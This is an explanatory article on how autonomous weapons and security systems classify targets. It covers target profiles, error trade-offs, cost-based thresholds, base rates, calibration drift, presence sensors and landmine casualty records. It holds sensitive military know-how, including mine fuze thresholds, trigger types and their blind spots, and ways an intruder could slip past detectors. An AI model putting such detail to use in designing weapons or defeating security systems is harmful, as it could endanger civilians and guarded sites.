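# Target classification criteria in autonomous security systems and the errors they make

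## What a target criterion is and which systems use one

An autonomous security system uses sensors to classify the people, animals and objects around it, then applies force, raises an alarm or recommends an action. Examples include a landmine and a camera whose software alerts a guard when it detects the outline of a pistol. Autonomous weapon systems are the subset that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Every autonomous security system needs a rule that separates what it acts on from what it ignores. The target criterion is the kind of evidence that rule uses, such as weight on a pressure plate, the shape of a vehicle, an object in somebody's hand, a way of moving, or a radio code that marks a friend.

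A target criterion is always a proxy for the intended target, such as weight for a soldier or a patch of heat for a tank's engine. It sometimes selects the wrong things and misses the right ones, and who suffers from these errors depends a good deal on which criterion the designer chose.

### From sensor to action

In a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, described the mechanism these systems share, which he calls the sensor-analysis-force process. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and a machine compares the data with conditions that somebody has encoded. If the data meet the conditions, the system applies force without a human looking at the data first. In a pressure mine, the sensor is a plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the force is the explosion. A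 gun-detecting camera follows the same sequence but raises an alarm instead of applying force.

Moyes separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what", a distinction he credits to remarks by the researcher Heather Roff. A gunner who shells a crossroads at noon has picked a place and a time because he believes the enemy is there. His intelligence may be wrong or the shell may fall short, but the shell doesn't rely on a description of an enemy, because the gunner has already judged where the enemy is. A commander who activates the second type of weapon supplies a description, and the weapon strikes whatever matches it. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains the consequence in the organisation's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*: "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the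 strike, not the user."

Some guided weapons sit between these two types, and Moyes allows for them in a note. A human selects one object, or its trace on a sensor, and the weapon then follows it. Many Ukrainian drones work this way. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes a "target lock" that keeps a drone following the object its pilot has marked, even after Russian jamming cuts the link, which often happens in the last seconds before impact. Because the pilot has already chosen the object, the software needs no general description of a target.

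Other drones do need a target criterion. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered Russian V2U drones found an Nvidia computer running AI software, and that the variants of late 2025 had no external communications hardware. This evidence comes from one side in the war, and the missing hardware shows that no pilot could steer the drone, but not how the software ranked what it saw. A strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is stronger evidence. Humans chose the general area, software chose the point of impact, and three civilians died at a petrol station. McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy, but in Moyes's terms the software applied force to a "what", because no human had picked the petrol station. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators recovered unencrypted, readable object-recognition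 code from the wreckage of what appears to be the same strike.

Sources disagree about how common such drones are. El HuffPost quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that humans are still significantly involved in every system now in the field, especially in choosing targets. McAuliffe cites a former Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who said that Ukraine had already used a drone in Crimea that could choose its own targets, but that it was not mass-produced. She also notes that makers of a module that guides a drone over its last 500 metres advertise fully autonomous versions.

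### The range of systems

Landmines respond to weight or to a pull on a wire. Sentry guns can fire at whoever enters a strip of ground, although the maker of one South Korean model, the Super aEgis II, added a human firing step at its customers' request (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, *Machines not targeting people*, 2021). Radar-seeking munitions loiter over an area and dive at a source whose signal matches a stored signature. Missile interceptors fire at objects that approach with a certain radar signature, speed and direction. Self-targeting drones run object recognition on camera images. All of these systems apply force, but gun-detecting cameras only alert people. The software marks a possible weapon in the picture, and a guard or police officer decides how to respond. Alert-only systems can still do harm, because a false alarm can send armed officers towards somebody who is holding an umbrella.

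Most autonomous weapons in service attack objects rather than people. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries now use them to defend against missiles and to attack radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent and nearly always with a human operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC expects the range of targets to broaden as militaries invest in loitering munitions and AI.

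In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that the usual definition is too broad to be useful, since it includes both a spring-loaded mine and an AI drone. On their reading, it could even cover a chatbot that picks foreign internet users and posts messages at them. They want a modular definition, with added terms for features such as whether a weapon attacks people or equipment, but they grant that the broad version is useful for elementary questions of control. How a sensor reading comes to count as a target is one such question, and the answer is easier to see in a mine than in a drone because a spring is easy to understand.

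### The target profile and the intended target set

The target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which a system acts. The intended target set is the things the operator wants it to act on. Moyes draws them as two overlapping circles, and his main point is that they never coincide exactly. A target profile can include only conditions that the system's sensors can detect, so if the only sensor is a pressure plate, the profile can describe an enemy only by pressure.

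He illustrates this with two mines. A common anti-personnel mine detonates under a load of more than about 10 kg. It is meant for soldiers, but almost anyone who can walk weighs more than that, and so do goats and handcarts. An anti-vehicle mine with a fuze that trips at about 150 kg has a much smaller profile, because far fewer things press that hard on the ground, and most of those are vehicles. The anti-vehicle mine differs from the anti-personnel mine mainly in having a different spring and a larger charge.

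A person can set off even an anti-vehicle mine, because a fuze responds to force and a moving body exerts more force than its weight. Sports biomechanics researchers at Loughborough University tested this in 2001 for the charity Landmine Action. According to a press report that Article 36 cites, they found that a skipping child can easily exceed the 150 kg at which a common anti-vehicle mine goes off. Fuzes also vary in how much force they need. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes put the usual figures at 5 or 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine and "maybe 30, 50 kilograms or more" for an anti-vehicle one. He was speaking loosely, but most adults on foot would set off an anti-vehicle mine with a 50 kg threshold.

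A mismatch can be a false positive or a false negative. A false positive is an entity outside the intended target set that the system treats as a target or threat, such as the child on the anti-vehicle mine. A false negative is an entity inside the intended target set that the system does not treat as a target or threat, such as a light vehicle that rolls over the same mine without setting it off. Russia told a United Nations weapons meeting in 2003 that modern anti-vehicle mines had fuzes able to classify an object with a probability above 0.95. Taken at face value, that means fewer than one mistake in twenty, but a single figure does not distinguish false positives, which could kill pedestrians, from false negatives, which could let tanks through.

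Designers can reduce hits on the wrong objects by accepting more missed targets, or the reverse. A torpedo that homes on the recorded sound of one particular warship will rarely hit anything else, but it may miss the warship if the sound has changed. A cruder profile catches more of the intended targets and more of everything else. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser to Article 36, points out in the podcast that missile defences have hit civilian aircraft because the aircraft also matched the profile. This can happen without any malfunction, because the system is acting on the readings its designers specified.

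This is why Moyes wants commanders to know everything that falls inside a profile, including things they don't want to hit. Suppose, in his example, that a manufacturer tests a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines only against armoured vehicles, then tells the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. The statement is true but badly misleading, because buses have hot engines too. Machine learning makes it harder to know what falls inside a profile. A mine's designer can list what weighs more than 10 kg, but the designer of a neural network that has learned its categories from example images may be unable to name the features that trigger recognition, and the objects that trigger it by mistake may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice.

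### Four questions inside one detection

A system that acts on a detection has resolved or skipped four separate questions.

- Is something there?
- Is it a person?
- Is it a threat?
- May the operator attack it?

Each criterion needs different evidence. A change in pressure, heat or movement is enough to show that something is there. To tell whether it is a person, a system needs shape, gait or a heat pattern. Even then, it matches a pattern that somebody has labelled and, as Sohrabi remarks in the podcast, does not recognise a human being in the way another human would. Threat is harder still to judge, because it combines what a person is able to do with what they intend to do. A camera may detect a rifle, which is evidence of ability, but no sensor measures intention, so a system has to infer it from how the person behaves or who they are with.

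Whether the operator may attack depends on the target's legal status, which can change while the sensor readings stay much the same. In Minor and colleagues, Moyes stresses that a combatant who is wounded and incapacitated, or who lays down his arms and surrenders, is hors de combat (out of the fight) and stops being a lawful target at that moment. The ICRC's position paper likewise treats status as a judgement that depends on context and is hard to reduce to a formula. Soldiers also misjudge status, often and under great stress, but that is a stronger argument for giving them better sensors than for leaving the question of status out.

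Simple systems act without answering all four questions. A mine detects something heavy and explodes without checking the other three. A gun-detecting camera detects an object that looks like a gun, and a hurried guard may take this to mean that its holder is dangerous. Many of the errors of later criteria also occur because the system or its operator takes a sensor's correct answer to one question as the answer to another.

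### The same detection can condemn or spare

Designers can also build a rule under which a match prevents an attack instead of triggering one. Moyes gives the general form as a profile with an exception, in which the weapon strikes anything that matches x unless y or z is nearby. The usual proposal is a weapon that shuts itself off when it detects an ambulance or a civilian.

A missed person is a human whom a system fails to recognise as human. Whether the error endangers that person depends on the system's rule for firing. Suppose a detector registers 95 of every 100 people who pass in front of it. If it controls a gun that fires at people, the gun does not fire at the five it misses, whether they are children or saboteurs. If it controls a gun that fires at anything that moves except people, the same software with the same error rate protects the 95 and exposes the five to fire. An accuracy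 figure for a person detector therefore cannot show whom the detector endangers unless one also knows what the system does with a match.

Proponents offer the exception as a way to reduce civilian deaths, and it may well do so on a single occasion. Moyes answers that a profile of protected things is as fallible as a profile of targets, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are harder to see in some conditions. He also fears that commanders who trust the exception will use the weapon where they would otherwise have held back, which would increase the number of attacks. He accepts the exception in tighter settings, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the protected things there are few and show up clearly on radar.

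### Eight entities approach a depot

The criteria can be compared by applying them to one scene. An army at war keeps ammunition in a fenced depot, and a security system watches the ground outside. One night, eight entities approach the fence. One is a deer. A child has wandered from a nearby village, a farmer is walking home with a hoe over his shoulder, and a civilian in a wheelchair is using the track along the fence. A guard is returning from patrol with his rifle, but his transponder, the radio device that should answer the system with a friendly code, has failed. One intruder carries a rifle in plain view, and another has a bomb under his coat. The last is an enemy soldier from an earlier assault who has dropped his rifle and is too badly wounded to fight.

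Something is there in all eight cases. The other three questions divide them.

| Entity | A person? | A threat? | May the operator attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | No | No | No reason to |
| Child | Yes | No | No |
| Farmer with a hoe | Yes | No | No |
| Wheelchair user | Yes | No | No |
| Guard with a failed transponder | Yes | No | No, he is on the operator's side |
| Intruder with a visible rifle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
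| Intruder with a hidden bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wounded attacker without his rifle | Yes | No longer | No, he is hors de combat |

Only the two intruders belong to the intended target set. The system has only sensor readings, not the facts in the table, and many of those readings are similar for entities it should tell apart. The guard and the first intruder are both adults on foot with rifles. An ordinary camera shows the second intruder as a man in a coat.

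The farmer is a false positive if the system treats him as a target, and the man with the bomb is a false negative if it ignores him. A person the system fails to recognize as human can be a false positive, a false negative or neither. If a gun that fires at people doesn't recognize the wheelchair user as human, it leaves her alone, which is the right result for a bad reason. A gun that spares people may fire on her because of the same mistake, which would make her a false positive.

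## Thresholds, base rates and the cost of each kind of error

Most sensors return a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as the load on a pressure plate or a score between 0 and 1 from image-recognition software. The system treats an entity as a target if the quantity exceeds a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold also determines how often the system strikes or flags the wrong people and how often it misses the right ones.

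No threshold avoids both kinds of error if the two groups' readings overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a simplified medical case. Eye pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who treats every patient at 30 or above will treat some healthy people and leave some with glaucoma untreated. Raising the cut-off within the overlap would reduce the first error but increase the second.

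### Four outcomes and a movable threshold

A yes-or-no decision about a target has four possible outcomes.

| | System treats it as a target | System does not |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the intended target set | True positive | False negative |
| Outside the intended target set | False positive | True negative |

The true positive rate is the share of entities inside the intended target set that the system treats as targets. The false positive rate is the share of entities outside the set that it treats as targets. The rates are shares of different groups, which matters when one group is much larger than the other.

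The names for these errors depend on what the system is designed to detect. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) classifies weapon systems' errors by whether an entity is protected. Under that scheme, attacking a farmer is a protection failure rather than a false positive, and sparing an intruder is a false protection.

Suppose a camera at the depot scores the eight entities by how likely each is to be carrying a rifle. The returning guard scores 0.93, the intruder with the visible rifle 0.91, the farmer with his hoe 0.60, the wheelchair user 0.30, the wounded attacker 0.20, the man with the hidden bomb 0.10, the child 0.05 and the deer 0.02.

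| Threshold | Intruders treated as targets (of 2) | Others treated as targets (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 (guard) |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 (guard, farmer) |
| 0.08 | 2 | 4 (guard, farmer, wheelchair user, wounded attacker) |
| 0 | 2 | 6 (everything) |

As the threshold falls, the numbers in both columns rise or stay the same. The threshold that flags the man with the bomb also flags four entities that the operator wants to leave alone.

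The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a system's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the system acts on nothing to the corner where it acts on everything. Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve but doesn't make it any better at telling targets from non-targets. In an example from Swets and colleagues, radiologists who call for follow-up whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% catch 80 of every 100 cancers and flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they catch 95 cancers and flag 50 healthy women.

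The area under the curve measures that ability as the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen real target higher than a randomly chosen other entity. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the depot scores, the intruder ranks higher in 7 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is about 0.58. The camera does so badly mainly because it looks for a rifle and the intruder is carrying a bomb.

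Better evidence moves the whole curve. Swets and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms, first unaided and then, months later, with a checklist of visual features and a probability of cancer that a statistical rule had computed from their own ratings. The area under the curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false positive rate of 20%, the radiologists went from finding 67% of the cancers to finding 80%. They could instead have kept detection at 67% and cut false positives from 20% to 8%, or taken some of each improvement. At the depot, a sensor that detects explosives under clothing would raise the bomber's score without raising the farmer's, and a working transponder would take the guard off the list, whereas adjusting the rifle camera's threshold can do neither.

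### The cost rule

Where on the curve the system should sit depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an entity is a threat, C(FP) the cost of acting against something harmless and C(FN) the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(FP), because it goes wrong only if the entity is harmless. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C(FN). Acting is the cheaper choice when

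(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN),

which rearranges to

p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, the system should act only when p, the probability that the target is a real threat, exceeds 0.9. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the threshold falls to 0.1. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so designers don't have to measure either error in pounds or lives.

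Charles Elkan set out this reasoning for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which points out that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. A bank may sensibly refuse a very large card payment that is most likely legitimate, and a guard may sensibly walk over to look at a man who is probably a farmer. The costs can differ from case to case, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case then needs its own threshold. Somebody ten metres from the ammunition could do more damage than somebody at the edge of the field, so the threshold for calling a guard should be lower for the person who is closer.

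The right threshold also depends on the response. Swets and colleagues suggest several thresholds on one scale when the possible responses are graded. The depot could turn on a floodlight at a score of 0.1, send a guard at 0.3, and either reserve force for scores above 0.9 or rule it out altogether. A single threshold would be wrong for at least two of these responses, because shining a floodlight on a farmer does almost no harm, while shooting him may kill him.

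Correct decisions to use force are rarely harmless. Killing an intruder whom the guards could have captured is also a loss. C(FP) then stands for the extra harm from acting against a harmless entity rather than leaving it alone, and C(FN) for the extra harm from leaving a threat alone rather than acting. Suppose killing a harmless person counts as 9 units of harm, missing a threat as 3 and killing a real intruder as 1. Ignoring the last figure gives a threshold of 9/12, or 0.75. Including it reduces the benefit of acting against a real intruder from 3 to 2 and raises the threshold to 9/11, or about 0.82.

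A sensor does not measure p directly. It supplies evidence, and the same evidence means different things in different places. The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence: how many times more often a given reading comes from a threat than from something harmless. If π is the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system observes, the cost rule becomes

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (C(FP) / C(FN)).

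Swets and colleagues credit a more general version of this rule, which includes benefits for correct decisions, to a 1954 paper on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. On a quiet night, perhaps one in 1,000 entities near the fence is an attacker. If wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, the evidence must favour "threat" by 999 × 9, or 8,991, to one to justify firing. During an assault in which half the people approaching are attackers, nine to one is enough. Swets and colleagues report that the thresholds people use in practice run from about 5 at the strict end to 1/5 at the lenient end. A threshold of 8,991 is far beyond that range, so a gun that followed the rule would hardly ever fire on a quiet night.

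### Who sets the costs

Often nobody sets the threshold deliberately. Elkan observes that standard learning methods aim for the fewest total errors and so, in effect, use a probability threshold of 0.5. According to its documentation, scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, also defaults to 0.5 for classifiers that output a probability. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes this default as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". An engineer who leaves it in place in a weapon is treating the killing of a harmless person as exactly as bad as missing an armed one, probably without realizing it.

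The Youden index, a popular method in medical testing, picks the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. Its formula doesn't include costs, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that it implies a ratio between the costs of a miss and a false positive, and that this ratio depends on how common the condition is. If one entity in 1,000 is a threat, using the index means treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false positive, a weighting few commanders would approve if it were stated explicitly.

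Doctors and health authorities face the same choice. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) finds that decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio they use, or unaware of it. Writers on autonomous weapons tend to leave it vague. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies signal detection theory to such weapons and gives the example of a "very high" cost for classing a civilian as a legitimate target, but a machine can't use that cost until it is expressed as a number.

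*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes that commanders define ethical measures before a simulation and choose among the options afterwards. During the simulation, software would weight each measure by how much it varies. Akay and colleagues accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should count for less, because they do not help to separate the options. That may be reasonable for ranking plans with equally high casualties, but it would be a poor way to decide how much weight a wrongful engagement should carry, because a harm that occurs in every scenario is no less serious. They concede that their weights differ from a human judgement of importance, and assume that the commander has already built that judgement into the measures.

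### Whether a wrongful killing can have a price

Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit, will say that C(FP), the cost of a false positive, cannot be given a value. This belief is clear enough when the facts are certain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how it should apply to an act that carries only a risk, perhaps a minuscule one, of killing an innocent person.

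*Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, an essay against absolute prohibitions of this kind, lists three answers. Under zero tolerance, any risk of killing an innocent person rules the act out, so a sentry gun could never fire, because no sensor is certain. Under total tolerance, the prohibition applies only to an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, so it would almost never restrain the gun. The third answer is to tolerate some level of risk in between, which means setting a threshold for firing. By the cost rule, a threshold of t counts one wrongful killing as equal to t / (1 − t) misses, which is 19 misses at a threshold of 0.95 and 99 at 0.99.

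The philosopher Seth Lazar considers in *In dubious battle* whether those who accept strict duties against killing could borrow a fixed standard from criminal law, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. He argues that this approach faces insurmountable difficulties, and also examines fitting such duties into decision theory. One awkward feature of a fixed standard is easier to see when a machine applies it repeatedly. If a gun fires 100 times at people who each have a 0.95 probability of being attackers, it should be expected to kill five who are not, even though every shot met the standard.

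The reply shows that an operator can't run such a gun without deciding how to weigh false positives against misses. It doesn't show that the operator has any right to make that decision. A false positive harms the farmer and a miss harms the guards, but only the guards' side chooses the threshold. An objector who rejects every such trade-off can consistently demand zero tolerance for false positives, which in practice means never letting a machine fire on the basis of a score.

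### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a gun-detecting camera makes 1,000,000 sightings of people, 10 of whom are carrying guns. It detects 95% of the guns and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the people without them. On average, it will raise 9.5 true alarms (10 × 0.95) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001). Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9.5 / 1,009.5, or just under 1%.

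The general formula, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives it, is

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Overall accuracy hides the problem. This camera is right about 99.9% of the time, but a camera that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time and would find no guns. The trap isn't peculiar to security. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) works through almost the same numbers for a search for alien radio signals, with 10 real signals in a million and an error rate of 0.1%, and arrives at a precision of about 1%.

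The same camera performs very differently where guns are common.

| Share of people carrying guns | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

A manufacturer could therefore test the camera on images in which half the people are armed, truthfully report that 99.9% of its alarms were correct, and sell it to a school where nearly all of its alarms will be wrong. These figures also measure how well the camera detects guns, not threats. The depot guard whose transponder failed is carrying a rifle, so an alarm about him is a correct gun detection but a false positive for the operator.

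Whether a precision of 1% is tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. If the million sightings are spread over a year, guards will answer about three alarms a day and find a gun every five or six weeks. Finding that many guns may justify sending a guard to check each alarm, although *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* warns that constant false alarms may lead staff to ignore real ones. A system that fired at whoever triggered an alarm would shoot about 105 unarmed people for each armed one.

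A detector would have to be far more accurate to overcome such a low base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) describes the same obstacle for the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. By its calculation, if 3% of defendants go on to be arrested for violence, a "high risk" label is right half the time only if the tool is 32 times as likely to give it to one of those defendants as to one of the others. In published evidence, the ratio for current tools is about 2 to 6. The imaginary camera is 950 times as likely to flag an armed person as an unarmed one, but with one gun per 100,000 people, it would need a ratio of 99,999 for half its alarms to be correct. At the same detection rate, it could raise only one false alarm per 105,000 unarmed people.

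Computer security has struggled with this for decades. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that software for detecting intruders on networks would produce too many false alarms to be useful unless its false positive rate was extremely low. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in 100, though a rare few got as low as one in 1,000.

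A stricter threshold can raise precision, up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match enough suspicious attributes. As the required number of matches rises, false positives fall very fast, but eventually real targets also fail to match, which offsets some of the gain in precision. Precision approaches 100% only when the system flags almost no one.

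### What a clean test can prove

These calculations assume the error rates are known, but low rates are hard to measure. A system that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is e, the chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − e) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their operations, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

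After 300 trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass such a test about one time in twenty. A tester would need to screen about 3,000 unarmed people without a false alarm to support the imaginary camera's false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 315,000 to support the lower rate at which half its alarms would be correct.

The trials must also be independent and must test the error being estimated. Three hundred video frames of one farmer are closer to one trial than to 300. Trials with armed soldiers measure misses, but not how often the system mistakes a hoe for a rifle. An error-free overall result may also include very few people from a particular group. If ten of the 300 people used wheelchairs, the bound for wheelchair users alone is about 26%, calculated with the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut works only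 above about 30 trials.

The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using the bound as a conservative estimate may lead to a bad result in a later decision, and recommends using everything already known about the likely rate. For example, a buyer who compared two cameras by their upper bounds might reject the better one only because its maker had run fewer trials.

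### Calibration and the move from test to field

The cost rule compares a probability with a threshold, but a classifier's score is not necessarily a probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the entities that score 0.9 are threats. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that the cost rule's threshold is best only for calibrated scores. If scores are uncalibrated, the engineer must correct them first or find a working threshold by trial. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, which usually rank cases in roughly the right order but give scores too close to 0 or 1.

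Scores also lose their calibration when the base rate changes. Engineers often train a detector on equal numbers of armed and unarmed people because real examples of the rare class are scarce. Elkan derives a correction for this, which can be expressed in odds. A score of 0.9 from such a detector means odds of nine to one that a person is armed. If only one person in 1,000 is armed where the detector is used, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who acted on the original score would wrongly believe that the person had met the 0.9 threshold.

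Recalibration corrects the probabilities that the scores represent, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling intruders from farmers. Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. If the farmer scores higher than the intruder before such an adjustment, he will still score higher afterwards.

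Elkan's correction assumes that only the mix of armed and unarmed people has changed, and that each group still looks as it did in training. A US Air Force experiment shows what can happen when that kind of assumption fails. Engineers gave a target-recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson told the news site Defense One that the program was then right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident. He blamed the training data, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. This is an officer's summary of one experimental program in 2021, without published data, so it is little guide to how often such failures occur. But it shows how badly the cost rule can go wrong when the score is wrong. A commander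 who sets the threshold at 0.9 means to treat a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a miss. If detections above the threshold are right only a quarter of the time, striking them makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is at least three times as bad as a wrongful strike.

Ordinary testing can overlook this kind of failure. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe how developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test sets. The test examples then come from the same places, seasons and sensors as the training examples, so a good result shows only that the system can handle similar data. The 3/n bound likewise holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Colijn and Podar add that accuracy declines as a war goes on, because surroundings and uniforms change, and even the legal definitions behind the labels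 can change.

Collecting new data is harder for armies than for makers of driverless cars, who can film pedestrians from every angle. Armies may have many overhead images of an enemy missile but very few from the ground, so developers increasingly train on artificial images. The enemy also has a reason to make the old data useless. An intruder at the depot who learns that the camera system detects rifles can wrap his in a blanket. The system will then miss him, even if the army chose its threshold carefully for last month's attackers.

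## Presence: acting on anything that enters a zone

Presence is the simplest target criterion. The system acts on anything that enters a zone and produces a large enough reading. A mine, for example, responds to weight, so hiding a rifle would not help an intruder cross a minefield. A reading shows only that something is there, so the operator has to determine by other means whether it is a person, a threat or a lawful target. In practice, operators choose where to put the zone and assume that nobody innocent will enter it.

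### How the triggers work

A pressure plate or a tripwire turns a mechanical force into an explosion or an alarm. Other triggers work at a distance. A passive infrared sensor measures heat radiation and reacts to a sudden change, such as a warm body crossing a cool background. Motion-detection software compares successive video frames and reacts when enough of the picture has changed. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. If an object is moving towards the radar, its echo returns at a slightly higher frequency, and the shift is

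Δf = 2vf / c,

where v is the object's speed towards the radar, f is the transmitted frequency and c is the speed of light. For a 10 GHz radar and a person walking straight at it at 1.5 metres per second, the shift is 100 Hz. A deer walking at the same speed produces the same shift. A person who walks across the beam produces almost none, so a radar that relies on the shift alone can miss him.

| Trigger | What it responds to | Harmless things that set it off | What it can miss |
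|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure plate | Force on the plate | Livestock, handcarts, children | Anyone who steps around it |
| Tripwire | A pull on the wire | Animals, falling branches | Anyone who sees it and steps over |
| Passive infrared | A change in heat radiation | Animals, sunlight on moving leaves | A person against ground near skin temperature |
| Video motion | A change between frames | Shadows, headlights, blown leaves | A very slow crawl, movement in fog |
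| Radar | Echoes, often only from moving objects | Animals, swaying branches, rain | A person behind a rise |

A higher threshold removes some of these errors. A stiffer spring keeps a goat from triggering a pressure sensor, and motion software can filter out small changes in the picture. But an attacker and a farmer of the same build produce much the same readings, so no threshold for weight, heat or speed will separate them.

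### What the boundary has to do

A mine goes off under nearly anyone who steps on it, attacker or farmer, so its reading has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't help tell them apart. The decision to use force therefore depends on the share of attackers among those who enter the zone. Under the cost rule, if a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, that share must exceed 90% before automatic force makes sense. Only the boundary can raise it, by changing who enters.

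Suppose 50 villagers and one attacker would cross an unfenced strip beside the depot in a year. Precision would be one in 51, or about 2%. A fence that stops 98% of the villagers but not the attacker raises it to 50%. To reach 90%, the fence would have to stop about 99.8% of the villagers. A fence that also deters attackers makes the depot safer but lowers precision, because a larger share of the people who still get in are innocent.

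The result also changes over time. Once the war ends and the attackers leave, no one who enters the zone is an attacker, so every later detonation under a person is a false positive.

### Nuisance alarms

Many presence sensors only raise an alarm. Security engineers call it a nuisance alarm when a sensor correctly detects something harmless, such as a deer or a branch, and a false alarm when the equipment goes off with no outside cause. Both are false positives. Their rates vary widely with weather, wildlife and sensitivity settings, so one site's rate is a poor guide to another's.

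Even a modest nuisance alarm rate per sensor produces many alarms along a whole fence. Suppose the depot has 20 lengths of fence, each with its own sensor, and each sensor produces one nuisance alarm a day. Guards would answer 7,300 nuisance alarms a year. If ten intruders also came that year and the sensors detected all of them, about one alarm in 730 would be real. A guard with a good camera can dismiss most of the others in seconds, but a gun wired to the same sensors would fire 20 times a day when no intruder was there.

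Nuisance alarms also tend to occur at the same time. Wind that shakes one section of fence also shakes the others, so an intruder can wait for a stormy night, when the guards have either turned down the sensitivity or stopped believing the alarms.

### The record of landmines

Anti-personnel mines provide the longest record of what happens when a weapon acts on presence alone. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts the casualties each year in its *Landmine Monitor*. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 84% of them were civilians.

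Human Rights Watch puts the number of civilians at 5,078, which is 73% of the 6,929 casualties, not 84%. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) gives the likely explanation, that the 84% refers only to casualties whose status investigators could establish. That would be about 6,050 people, leaving the status of nearly 900 unknown. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that children made up half of the civilian casualties of known age, compared with 36% over the whole period since 1999.

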